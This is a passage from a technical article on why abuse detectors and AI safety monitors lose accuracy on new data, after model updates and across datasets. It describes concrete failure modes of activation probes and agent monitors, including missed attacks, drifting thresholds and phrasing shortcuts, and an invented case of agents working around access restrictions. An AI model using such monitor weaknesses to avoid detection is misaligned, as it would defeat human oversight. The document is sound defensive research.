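The share of traffic flagged is a = πR + (1 − π)F, where π is the prevalence, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. The method works because F is almost equal to a when π is much smaller than a. For example, if the prevalence is 1 in 100,000 and 0.05% of traffic is flagged, the false positive rate must be between 0.049% and 0.050%. Hate on Twitter is too common for this approximation. With a prevalence of 0.7% and a flagged share of 1%, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.0%, depending on the recall, so the fourth step is essential.

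The sample also has to contain enough flagged transcripts to estimate their share of traffic. If 100 transcripts in a sample of 10,000 exceed the threshold, the true share of traffic above it is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Estimating a share of 0.05% with the same relative accuracy requires 200,000 transcripts. Scoring that many is affordable with a probe, but much less so with a large prompted model.

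The scores in the sample must also refer to the same unit as the flags, or recall can look too high, as it did for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The rates in *AgentDecept* raise a similar issue because they refer to single turns. If one flagged turn sends a transcript to review, and turns are independent, a false positive rate of 2% per turn means that 33% of harmless 20-turn transcripts will be flagged. *Did you lie?* reports that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, can make recall at a fixed false positive rate vary widely.

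An operator cannot estimate recall from harmless traffic. That requires true cases from the new traffic, and a random sample will contain enough of them only if they are fairly common. At a prevalence of 0.7%, 20,000 labelled tweets contain about 140 hateful ones, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about 7 points. If only 1 transcript in 100,000 is a true case, people would have to label 10 million transcripts to find about 100 cases. Developers of AI monitors therefore also use staged cases. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks alongside audits of current traffic. Recall on staged cases is a good guide only if the monitor scores real misbehaviour about as highly as staged misbehaviour. It may not, since the lie detectors that did well on instructed lies did badly on spontaneous ones.

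## Testing on later data and keeping the detector current

Tonneau and colleagues' sample covers a single day in September 2022. A detector that works well on it may do worse a year later, when people argue about different events and use different words. Researchers test for this with a chronological split, training the detector on earlier posts and testing it on later ones. A random split mixes the dates, so the detector can learn from posts about the same events as the test posts. A deployed monitor never has that advantage, because every case it scores is newer than its training data.

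### Five datasets split by date

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two kinds of split on five datasets. For the chronological split, they sorted the abusive and the harmless posts separately, trained on the first 70% of each and tested on the last 15%. Prevalence is therefore the same in training and testing and can't explain a loss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on more text, for English, and versions of BERT for the other languages. These are the macro-F1 scores:

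| Dataset | Period | Random split | Chronological split | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | −16.9 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | −9.7 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | −0.8 |
| Chinese posts about gender | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | −0.7 |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | −0.5 |

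If we ignore the Chinese posts, longer periods go with larger losses. But the Chinese posts cover by far the longest period, and BERT lost almost nothing on them. (Logistic regression, which only counts words, lost 4.5 points.)

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to topics. The Chinese dataset's creators had searched for lasting terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination". In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, most of the abuse in the later tweets was about the cooking show whose hashtag they had searched for. In the test tweets, the word most strongly correlated with abuse was "kat", the name of a contestant, which a detector trained on the earlier tweets would not have learned to connect with sexism. It tended to miss insults that mentioned only contestants' names and to catch those that also contained words like "girls" or "blondes". For the best English detector, recall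 on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40% while precision rose from 83% to 88%, so an operator who checked only whether flags were correct would have thought the detector was improving.

Changes in vocabulary don't predict the loss much better than elapsed time does. The overlap between training and test vocabulary fell by almost the same amount in the Italian and Spanish datasets (0.017 and 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the loss was 9.7 points in Italian and 0.8 points in Spanish.

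Part of the loss on Waseem and Hovy's tweets may come from the two people who wrote most of the hateful ones. If they were active at different times, a chronological split would partly remove the leak that Arango and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of topics.

Deleting topical words made the best detector worse on both splits. Its score fell from 0.876 to 0.818 on the easier random split and from 0.747 to 0.721 on the chronological split. Because the random-split score fell further, the gap between the two narrowed from 12.9 to 9.7 points.

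#### A prompted model that improved

Jin and colleagues also prompted OpenAssistant, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to judge the English tweets. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, its macro-F1 was 0.643 with the random split and 0.715 with the chronological one. The model was not trained on the earlier tweets, so its two scores differ only because the test tweets differ. The later tweets were easier for it, perhaps because the abuse was more explicit (8.4% of them contained a swear word, against 5.6% of the random ones). On the later tweets it scored higher than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had been 19 points ahead on the random split.

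Comparing a random split with a chronological one therefore changes the test posts as well as the training posts. A cleaner design keeps the test posts fixed. If D is a set of later posts, f_old a detector trained only on earlier posts, and f_recent a detector trained on equally many posts that include some from D's period, then

loss from ageing = M(f_recent, D) − M(f_old, D)

Both detectors face the same difficulty and the same prevalence, so neither can account for the difference.

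### Gradual and abrupt change

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used this design on reader comments that a German newspaper's moderators had accepted or rejected. They trained one detector on comments up to November 2019 and another on an equally large set drawn from the whole period up to June 2020. On comments from the last eight months, the first had an F1 score of 0.590 and the second 0.632.

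In the monthly scores, the older detector was 1 to 5 points behind from November to February. In March 2020, when "corona" and "lockdown" entered the comments, the gap jumped to 12 points, then stayed between 8 and 10 until June. Regular retraining can deal with gradual change, but a monthly schedule is too slow for an event that changes what people talk about within days.

The newer detector's F1 also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, so the later comments were harder to classify or contained a different proportion of abuse. Without the newer detector for comparison, we would have attributed the older one's entire 18-point fall to ageing. But only a third of the newer detector's training set came from the test months, so the gap between the two detectors probably understates how much ageing lowers F1.

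Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into four-month blocks, and trained and tested detectors on every pair of blocks. Scores fell by up to 31 points when the test block was later than the training block, but fell little or not at all when it was earlier. A good score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a detector is up to date.

### Recent data against more data

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, asked whether a small amount of recent data is worth more than a large amount of old data. They had 11,009 labelled Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, and about 2,000 for each month from September 2018 to February 2019. They trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the five test months from October:

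| Training data | Number of tweets | AlBERTo | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 only | 11,000 | 0.628 | 0.570 |
| Previous month only | 2,000 | 0.679 | 0.612 |
| All months since September 2018 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 0.689 | 0.625 |
| 2015 to 2017 and previous month | 13,000 | 0.662 | 0.616 |
| 2015 to 2017 and all months since September 2018 | 13,000 to 21,000 | 0.678 | 0.625 |

Training AlBERTo on 2,000 tweets from the previous month gave a score 5 points higher than training it on 11,000 old ones, and adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered the score slightly. But the two sets differed in more than age, because Twitter's software had cut the old tweets off at 140 characters, whereas the recent ones were complete, like the test tweets.

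Another result from the same paper is better known but is weaker evidence. When AlBERTo was trained only on the old tweets, its F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.557 in September to 0.330 in February. Over those months, the share of hateful tweets fell from 32.5% to 8.6%, which lowers F1 by itself. AlBERTo's recall rose from 54% to 71%, and its false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 17% to 24%. If both rates had stayed at their September values, the change in prevalence would have reduced F1 to about 0.32. The decline is therefore not evidence that the detector had aged, although *No Time Like the Present* presents it as severe degradation and *HALTT* (2026) still cites the paper as evidence of sharp drops over time.

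A newer study has the same problem. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 detectors, most of them prompted language models, on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Another model never answered "hateful", and its scores on the harmless class imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. On that basis, GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years and its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The lower share of hateful posts explains about 13 of the 16 points by which F1 fell. Also, where the developers disclose a date, the models' training data runs to 2021 or later, so most of the test posts came from a period that the training data already covered.

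None of the detectors' rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks predicted their ranking on the dated posts. The rank correlations were between −0.28 and −0.15, and their margins of error included zero.

### When the monitored model changes

AI developers replace the monitored model every few months. This doesn't affect a monitor that reads only users' requests, but a probe reads the model's activations, which can change even when users keep sending the same prompts.

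Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and scored the same test prompts with the unchanged probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 5 points or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of all their tests, and probes for refusals were the least fragile, with 8%. In a smaller comparison, AUROC fell by 8 points for probes that read the model's answers and by 3 points for probes that read prompts.

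Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information the probes needed was usually still in the models. Retraining a monitor of prompts requires no new labels, because a harmful prompt remains harmful when the model changes. The developer only has to run the old labelled prompts through the new model. A monitor of answers needs new labels, because the new model will write different answers.

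#### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the threshold fixed as well as the probe. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied both to the next public version of the model. They ran 18 such tests, of which these four show the range:

| Update | False positive rate, as a multiple of the old one | Recall | AUROC |
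|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (8B, chat) | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu 3, last stage of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple in the table is higher than the ratio of these two averages because it averages the ratios from many resamplings. In the last row, the monitor missed far more attacks and raised almost no false alarms, so staff would have noticed only that they had fewer alerts to review. AUROC changed by at most 0.6 points in each of the 18 tests, so a check based on AUROC would have passed every update.

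The false positive rate at least doubled in nine of the ten tests that began with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It doubled or halved in only two of the eight that began with a chat model. Shire and Kim caution that the tests also differed in how they formatted the prompts. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared the weights of probes fitted at successive stages of training the OLMo models. The cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.72 to 0.83 between the base model and the later stages, and at least 0.998 between the later stages themselves.

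To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset it at the top 1% of those scores. In the nine tests where they report this repair, the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Recall did not always recover fully, and in the first row it ended at 35%, below the original 40%. The stored prompts have to be harmless, because ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 would fill the entire top 1%.

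Duan found large losses in AUROC, while Shire and Kim found none. Several differences between their probes could have affected the results. Duan trained probes on about 600 prompts or fewer and used only the last token, at six fixed layers. Shire and Kim trained theirs on 3,200 prompts and averaged over tokens, at the layer that had worked best. Shire and Kim say their data can't explain why the results differ, so a developer should check both the detector's ranking and its threshold.

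#### Updating a probe without labels

If the labelled prompts are no longer available, a developer can run unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or its AUROC exceeded 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such maps and found that neither reliably returned the false positive rate to its target.

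Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, make a probe that can be moved to an entirely different model. They describe each case by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. To move the probe, developers only need to run the anchors through the new model, and the anchors don't need labels. On two datasets of harmful conversations, a moved probe had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for probes of the same kind trained directly on the new model. That is adequate while developers train a new probe, but not as a permanent substitute for one.

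Keeping a detector current is hardest when the model it monitors is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to lower a harmfulness probe's score. Probes refitted during this training turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original, at which point the old and new weights were almost unrelated. Harmful content remained detectable as long as the researchers kept refitting the probe.

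### New tools, new tasks and rapid retraining

There seem to be no published tests of a fixed monitor on an AI agent that gains a new tool, or of a prompted or fine-tuned monitor of a model's answers across successive versions of that model. The nearest evidence is Kramár and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on short requests missed nearly every attack in long ones. Giving an agent access to a code repository could suddenly lengthen its monitor's inputs in the same way.

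Developers can also respond to a newly discovered attack by adding a few examples of it to the training data and updating the detector within hours. The studies of model updates provide little evidence of how well this works. Duan's sequence of repairs included fitting part of the probe on a few labels, but the map, which takes less effort, always met the criterion first. Florio and colleagues' smallest training set had 2,000 tweets, far more than a developer will have on the day of an attack. Rapid updating is also risky because attackers may supply some of the new examples. Shire and Kim cite a demonstration of such poisoning against jailbreak classifiers.

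### What to re-test, and when to retrain

Before deployment, the operator should store sets of harmless cases and true cases, with the detector's score for each case. With about 2,500 harmless cases, the operator can distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, but with 1,000 can reliably detect only a tripling of the rate. For a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 true cases and about 4 with 400. These numbers apply to each category of misbehaviour that the operator wants to track separately.

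1. **After any update to the monitored model,** run both sets through the new version and score them with the old detector and threshold. Include quantised versions. For a monitor of answers, have the new model write fresh answers to the same prompts, and label them.
2. **If the false positive rate has moved but AUROC has not,** reset the threshold. If AUROC has fallen by 5 points, the cut-off Duan used, or recall is still too low after the reset, refit the detector.
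3. **After adding a tool or a type of task,** collect harmless transcripts that use it and stage some misbehaviour with it. The stored sets predate the change and cannot reveal its effect.
4. **Every month, and within days of a major event,** label a random sample of recent traffic and add any confirmed cases from other sources, such as user reports. Cases found only through the detector's own flags would make its recall look perfect.
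5. **Before deploying a retrained detector,** keep the newest month out of its training data and compare it with the old detector on that month. Then repeat the tests with held-out datasets and categories, because the same attack can be easy to detect in one model's activations and invisible in another's, as Fomin found.

If the share of traffic flagged changes but the stored harmless cases still score as before, the traffic has changed rather than the model. New labels are needed then, and also when a run of missed cases shares an unfamiliar word, target or tool. Florio and colleagues' monthly sets of 2,000 recent tweets, roughly 200 to 650 of them hateful, are a reasonable guide to how many labels a fine-tuned text detector needs. If a type of misbehaviour is too rare to yield 200 real cases, most of the cases will have to be staged.

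## Finding out why a detector failed to transfer

Collecting new labels and retraining is expensive and does not fix every failure. A detector may score badly on new data because it learned to recognise a topic instead of abuse, or because the people who labelled the new data defined abuse differently. In the second case, the detector may be working as intended.

A result from learning theory helps to separate the possible causes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a detector's error on new data:

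error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

The error on old data is the share of cases that the detector gets wrong in an in-distribution test.

D, the divergence, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two detectors of the same type, such as two linear probes on the same activations, can differ between the old data and the new. It is the largest such difference for any pair. For example, one detector might look for sexist remarks and another for mentions of football. If nearly every mention of football in the training tweets is sexist and nearly every sexist remark mentions football, the two detectors nearly always agree on those tweets, so training cannot determine which is right. On ordinary tweets they often disagree, so D is large.

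λ is the lowest total error, on old and new data together, that any single detector of the type can achieve. If λ is large, no detector of that type does well on both, and training on the old data can't be expected to produce a good detector for the new.

To prove the limit, let h be the detector and h* the one with the lowest total error. Wherever h is wrong on new data, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's error there is at most h*'s error plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than on the old data. On the old data the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the limit.

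The limit is usually too loose to predict a detector's score. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier mislabels 5% of each group, D is at least 0.90, and the limit permits almost any error rate. Datasets are often that easy to tell apart, as Fomin found with a dataset-identity classifier. The formula is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

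### Labels that disagree

When two datasets label the same post differently, a larger model or better features, such as richer activations, cannot help, because the post has the same features in both datasets. Suppose the datasets contain the same posts, but the labels differ on a share q of them. A detector gives each post one label, so it is wrong about each of those posts in one dataset or the other. Its error rates on the two datasets add up to at least q. This is true of every detector, so λ is also at least q.

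The two common conversions of Davidson and colleagues' labels disagree on tweets that are offensive but not hate speech, which make up 77% of the dataset, so q is 77%. A single detector can match both sets of labels only if its input also specifies which definition applies.

λ can also be large because the type of detector is too weak to express a rule that fits both datasets, and then better features do help. An obvious test is to train one detector on both datasets and see whether it does well on each. But a good result does not prove that the labels agree. The detector may recognise where a post came from and apply each dataset's own rule.

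Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling to differ little between sources, which is reasonable for their example of tagging parts of speech but not for abuse. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions used in six datasets. Waseem and Hovy had eleven criteria for hate speech, including support for certain hashtags. Davidson and colleagues used a general definition, which covered language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to humiliate its members.

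Fortuna and colleagues then represented each class of posts by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word. The five classes closest to Davidson and colleagues' hate speech included HatEval's hate speech but not Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to Jigsaw's "toxic" Wikipedia comments than to a dataset of misogynous tweets. These distances are indirect evidence about the class definitions, because word vectors also reflect topic and platform.

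In another experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective on all six datasets. Its F1 on hate speech was higher for Davidson and colleagues' tweets than for HatEval's. Prevalence can't explain this, because hate made up 26% of the Davidson tweets used in the comparison and 42% of HatEval's, which should have made F1 higher on HatEval. Differences in vocabulary could still explain it.

*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) gives a more direct example. Founta and colleagues' annotators labelled a tweet as hateful although it used a racial slur in a reclaimed, friendly sense. Davidson and colleagues' annotators consistently labelled similar tweets as offensive rather than hateful.

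The check is to relabel a sample under one definition:

1. Draw about 200 cases at random from each dataset and mix them.
2. Have the same people label all of them under one written definition, without seeing the original labels or the detector's verdicts.
3. Score the detector again with the new labels. If the gap between the datasets closes, the labels caused it.

If relabelling 200 cases changes 30% of the labels, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Relabelling only the detector's errors would take less work, but it would overstate the detector's accuracy, because a changed label could only turn an error into a success. Labels on AI data need the same check. In Hopkins and colleagues' lie-detection study, a second round of judging changed about a quarter of the labels.

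### Topics that stand in for abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple classifier on six datasets. It generally scored lower on datasets where less of the abuse contained an abusive word, as one would expect. The exception was Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where only 44% of the abusive tweets contained such a word but the classifier still reached a macro-F1 of 0.805.

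To find out why, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the share of abuse among posts containing a word w with the share among all posts:

PMI(w) = log₂( P(abusive | w) / P(abusive) )

In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten words were nearly all swear words and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search terms had brought in many sexist tweets about women commenting on football. An older dataset had the same problem with the word "Jew". About 14% of its posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, which gives a PMI of about 2.5.

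Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse, and macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747. The classifier had evidently used those words, but this test doesn't measure how much they harm transfer. The researchers measured that in another test, by running the classifier on 500 random new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% were abusive, so at least 65% of the tweets were false alarms.

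The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.53 to 0.62 on the other five datasets, whereas classifiers trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets and on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments scored about 0.85 on each other's data. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling by topic in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, since the other two training datasets began with random samples.

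Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, questioned this explanation because the six datasets also came from different platforms. They applied both kinds of sampling to comments from each of two platforms. On Wikipedia, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random sampling and 0.52 with topic-based sampling. On Civil Comments, it was 0.34 and 0.29. Topic-based sampling made abuse harder to detect, but the difference between platforms was larger. These were in-distribution tests, so they do not measure transfer. Still, a developer cannot diagnose a failure only from how a dataset was collected, and has to look at the words in it.

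#### Harmless data have topics too

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, looked for misleading topics among harmless posts. They ran a topic model on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments to group words that tend to occur together. Eleven of the 20 topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing articles, citing sources and deleting images. These 11 topics covered 58% of the normal comments and 18% of the toxic ones, or 54% of all comments.

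They trained BERT on the comments and tested it on tweets, then deleted the normal comments on Wikipedia-specific topics and trained it again:

| Test tweets | Flagged, all comments in training | Flagged, Wikipedia-specific normal comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta and colleagues, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
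| Founta and colleagues, normal | 4% | 3% |

Deleting normal comments raises the share of toxic ones in training, which by itself would make the detector flag more text, both toxic and normal. But recall rose while the false positive rate fell slightly, so the change in topics must have helped. A further experiment suggests why, since BERT flagged far more normal tweets when it was trained only on comments about Wikipedia-specific topics. It had apparently learned that harmless text is about editing an encyclopaedia, and so flagged other text. An AI monitor whose harmless examples all come from one source, such as coding sessions, could likewise flag harmless behaviour in other settings.

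But topics explain only a small part of this failure. After the deletion, recall on sexist tweets was still 66 points lower than on abusive ones. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point to the definition of toxicity used by Wikipedia's annotators, who labelled a comment as toxic if its rudeness was likely to drive people out of a discussion. A sexist stereotype in polite words may not meet that standard. Toxic comments about the relevant groups were also scarce in the Wikipedia data. The overall macro-F1 of about 0.90 hid the problem because 72% of the offensive test tweets were in the easy abusive class.

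An investigator can check for misleading topics by listing the 50 to 100 words with the highest PMI for each class, including the harmless one. The list should leave out words that occur in fewer than about 20 cases, since a word seen three times can reach the top by chance. The investigator can then repeat the football test for each suspicious word by drawing a few hundred random new cases that contain it and comparing the share flagged with the share that is harmful. This step matters because a suspicious feature may have little effect in practice. When Fomin removed 14 shortcuts from a probe, its AUROC hardly changed.

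### Keywords and implicit abuse

A detector can also rely on words that do have a connection with abuse. Slurs and swear words are good evidence, but people use them harmlessly, and much abuse contains none. Yin and Zubiaga studied both kinds of exception with a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. They divided three datasets by label and by whether a post contained a listed word. One of the datasets was AbuseEval, in which experts had relabelled the tweets in OLID. Percentages calculated from their counts are as follows:

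| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Offensive or abusive, among posts with a keyword | Offensive or abusive, among posts without one | Abusive posts without a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% | 26% | 74% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 99% | 84% | 22% | 2% |
| Founta and colleagues | 32% | 83% | 8% | 46% |

Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT on each of the three datasets, and each time it tended to call any post without a keyword harmless. It wrongly flagged harmless posts with a keyword most often on Founta and colleagues' data, where keywords are most informative, and least often on Davidson and colleagues' data. Nearly all of Davidson and colleagues' harmless tweets contain a keyword, so a detector trained on this dataset cannot succeed by looking for keywords alone. In the cross-dataset tests, BERT did best on harmless posts without keywords and had particular trouble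 with implicit abuse (abuse without a keyword).

An in-distribution test can miss this weakness. For example, Davidson and colleagues' data contain only 22 hateful tweets without a keyword, which is too few to measure a detector's recall on such tweets to within 20 percentage points.

Overall recall can also fall because the mix of abuse has changed, even if the detector catches each kind as often as before. Suppose it catches 90% of abuse that contains a keyword and 40% of abuse that doesn't. If 98% of abusive posts contain a keyword, as in Davidson and colleagues' data, recall is 89%. If only 26% do, as in AbuseEval, recall is 53%.

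A developer can therefore score four groups separately: harmful cases with and without a keyword, and harmless cases with and without one. If the error rates within each group are the same on old and new data, the detector failed to transfer because the mix of groups changed. If they differ, something else is wrong as well. A keyword list can't recognise a disguised slur, so someone should read the cases without keywords by hand before concluding that the detector fails on subtle abuse. For an AI monitor, a developer can build the list from the words with the highest PMI in the training data.

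### Surface patterns in probes for malicious prompts

Wang and colleagues applied similar tests to their probes for harmful requests, which had been almost perfect in-distribution. The probes caught 0% to 43% of requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not in the training data, but correctly passed 79% to 95% of prompts in an unseen harmless set.

Conflicting labels are an unlikely cause. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the underlying models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each dataset correctly, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore apply one rule that fits nearly all of these labels, but the probes had learned something else.

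To find out what, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent, while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responded only to harmfulness should pass these cleaned prompts. Across three models and four datasets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their innocent meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and a set of harmless instructions:

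| Model | Original data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, meaning the way people typically phrase harmful requests. The experiment supports this, but it lacks one control. It included harmless requests both in that phrasing and reworded by GPT-4o, but harmful requests only in their usual phrasing. If the probes classify everything GPT-4o rewords as harmless, their accuracy on reworded harmless requests would rise for that reason alone. A developer who repeats the test should also include reworded harmful requests.

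Different phrasing may also explain why recall on the unseen datasets was so low. The probes in that test had learned from harmful prompts that were mostly questions and harmless prompts that were instructions. AdvBench consists of instructions, such as a demand for ways to get firearms illegally, so a probe that had learned to associate instructions with harmlessness would miss most of it. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

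They also name trigger words as a surface pattern, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". This evidence is weaker because such questions often have the same form as harmful requests, and the cleaned prompts, which had that form but not the alarming words, caused false alarms at least as often. Separating the effect of the words from that of the form would require testing the same questions with the alarming words replaced.

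Wang and colleagues argue that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, because their probes failed on three different layers and with three types of classifier. But every probe was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. In Fomin's held-out tests, where training used many datasets, the figures were 91% and 43%. The two studies differ in other ways, but narrow training data probably contributed to the failure.

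#### When better features do help

Some of the loss can come from the activations a probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. With the same labels and training prompts, average AUROC on entirely held-out datasets rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose scores were already high.

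An instruction to sort messages into classes called only "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, so the instruction's vocabulary can't explain the improvement. An unrelated sentence about the ocean had no effect on Llama's score but raised Gemma's by 1.3 points, so part of Gemma's gain comes from reading the activations at a later position. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probes detect harmfulness itself. But their method can be used to check for weak features, by changing only what the probe reads and seeing whether the held-out score improves.

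### One fall, two possible causes

In this invented example, a company trains a monitor to flag unauthorised actions in transcripts of AI agents, using transcripts from its software teams. On held-back transcripts from those teams, half of them harmful, the monitor's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. The company then tests it on 400 transcripts from the finance department, again half of them harmful. Recall falls to 65% and the false positive rate rises to 35%, so accuracy falls from 90% to 65%.

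Prevalence is the same in both tests, so it can't be the reason the detector failed to transfer. A badly placed threshold can't be the only reason either, because it would move recall and the false positive rate in the same direction, and here recall fell while the false positive rate rose.

The developers suspect two causes. The finance department may have labelled its transcripts under another definition, or the monitor may rely on the phrase "access denied". That phrase occurs in 95% of the harmful training transcripts, where agents often worked around a restriction, and in 5% of the harmless ones. These are the results that the checks would give in each case:

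| Check on the finance transcripts | If the labels disagree | If the monitor relies on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate, original labels | 65% and 35% | 65% and 35% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that tells finance from software transcripts | 97% | 97% |
| Labels changed by relabelling under the training definition | 116 of 400 | 12 of 400 |
| Recall and false positive rate, new labels | 90% and 12% | 66% and 34% |
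| Harmful transcripts flagged, with the phrase | 80 of 120 (67%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Harmful transcripts flagged, without the phrase | 50 of 80 (63%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Harmless transcripts flagged, with the phrase | 30 of 80 (38%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Harmless transcripts flagged, without the phrase | 40 of 120 (33%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| Harmless transcripts flagged after the phrase is inserted | 2 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

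The classifier that tells the departments apart doesn't help, because the transcripts look different in both cases. Relabelling should come next, since all the other checks use the labels to count errors.

Suppose that relabelling changes 116 labels and nearly restores the old scores. The developers read the disputed transcripts and find that the finance department counted an action as authorised if a manager approved it, even afterwards, and as unauthorised otherwise, even if the user had allowed it. Under the training definition, all that matters is whether the user had allowed the action at the time. The monitor needs no repair if the company keeps the training definition, but if it adopts the finance department's, it has to relabel its training data. Adding more transcripts labelled under the training definition would not help, because even a perfect detector under that definition would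 agree with only 284 of the 400 finance labels, or 71%.

Now suppose that relabelling changes only 12 labels and the scores stay low. The developers divide the transcripts by the phrase and find that it largely determines the verdict. They can then test whether this accounts for the whole fall, by applying the four rates in the right-hand column to the mix of transcripts in the training data:

recall = 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.89

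false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09

These scores are nearly identical to the original in-distribution scores. The monitor works as it did before, but in the finance department the phrase occurs in 60% of harmful transcripts and 40% of harmless ones, so it is no longer a good sign of harm.

The remaining check confirms that the phrase itself causes the flags, rather than something that accompanies it. The developers take 50 harmless transcripts that the monitor had not flagged and insert an access error, which the agent simply reports to the user. The monitor now flags 37 of them. The developers need to train it on transcripts that break the association between access errors and harm, both harmless ones with access errors and harmful ones without.

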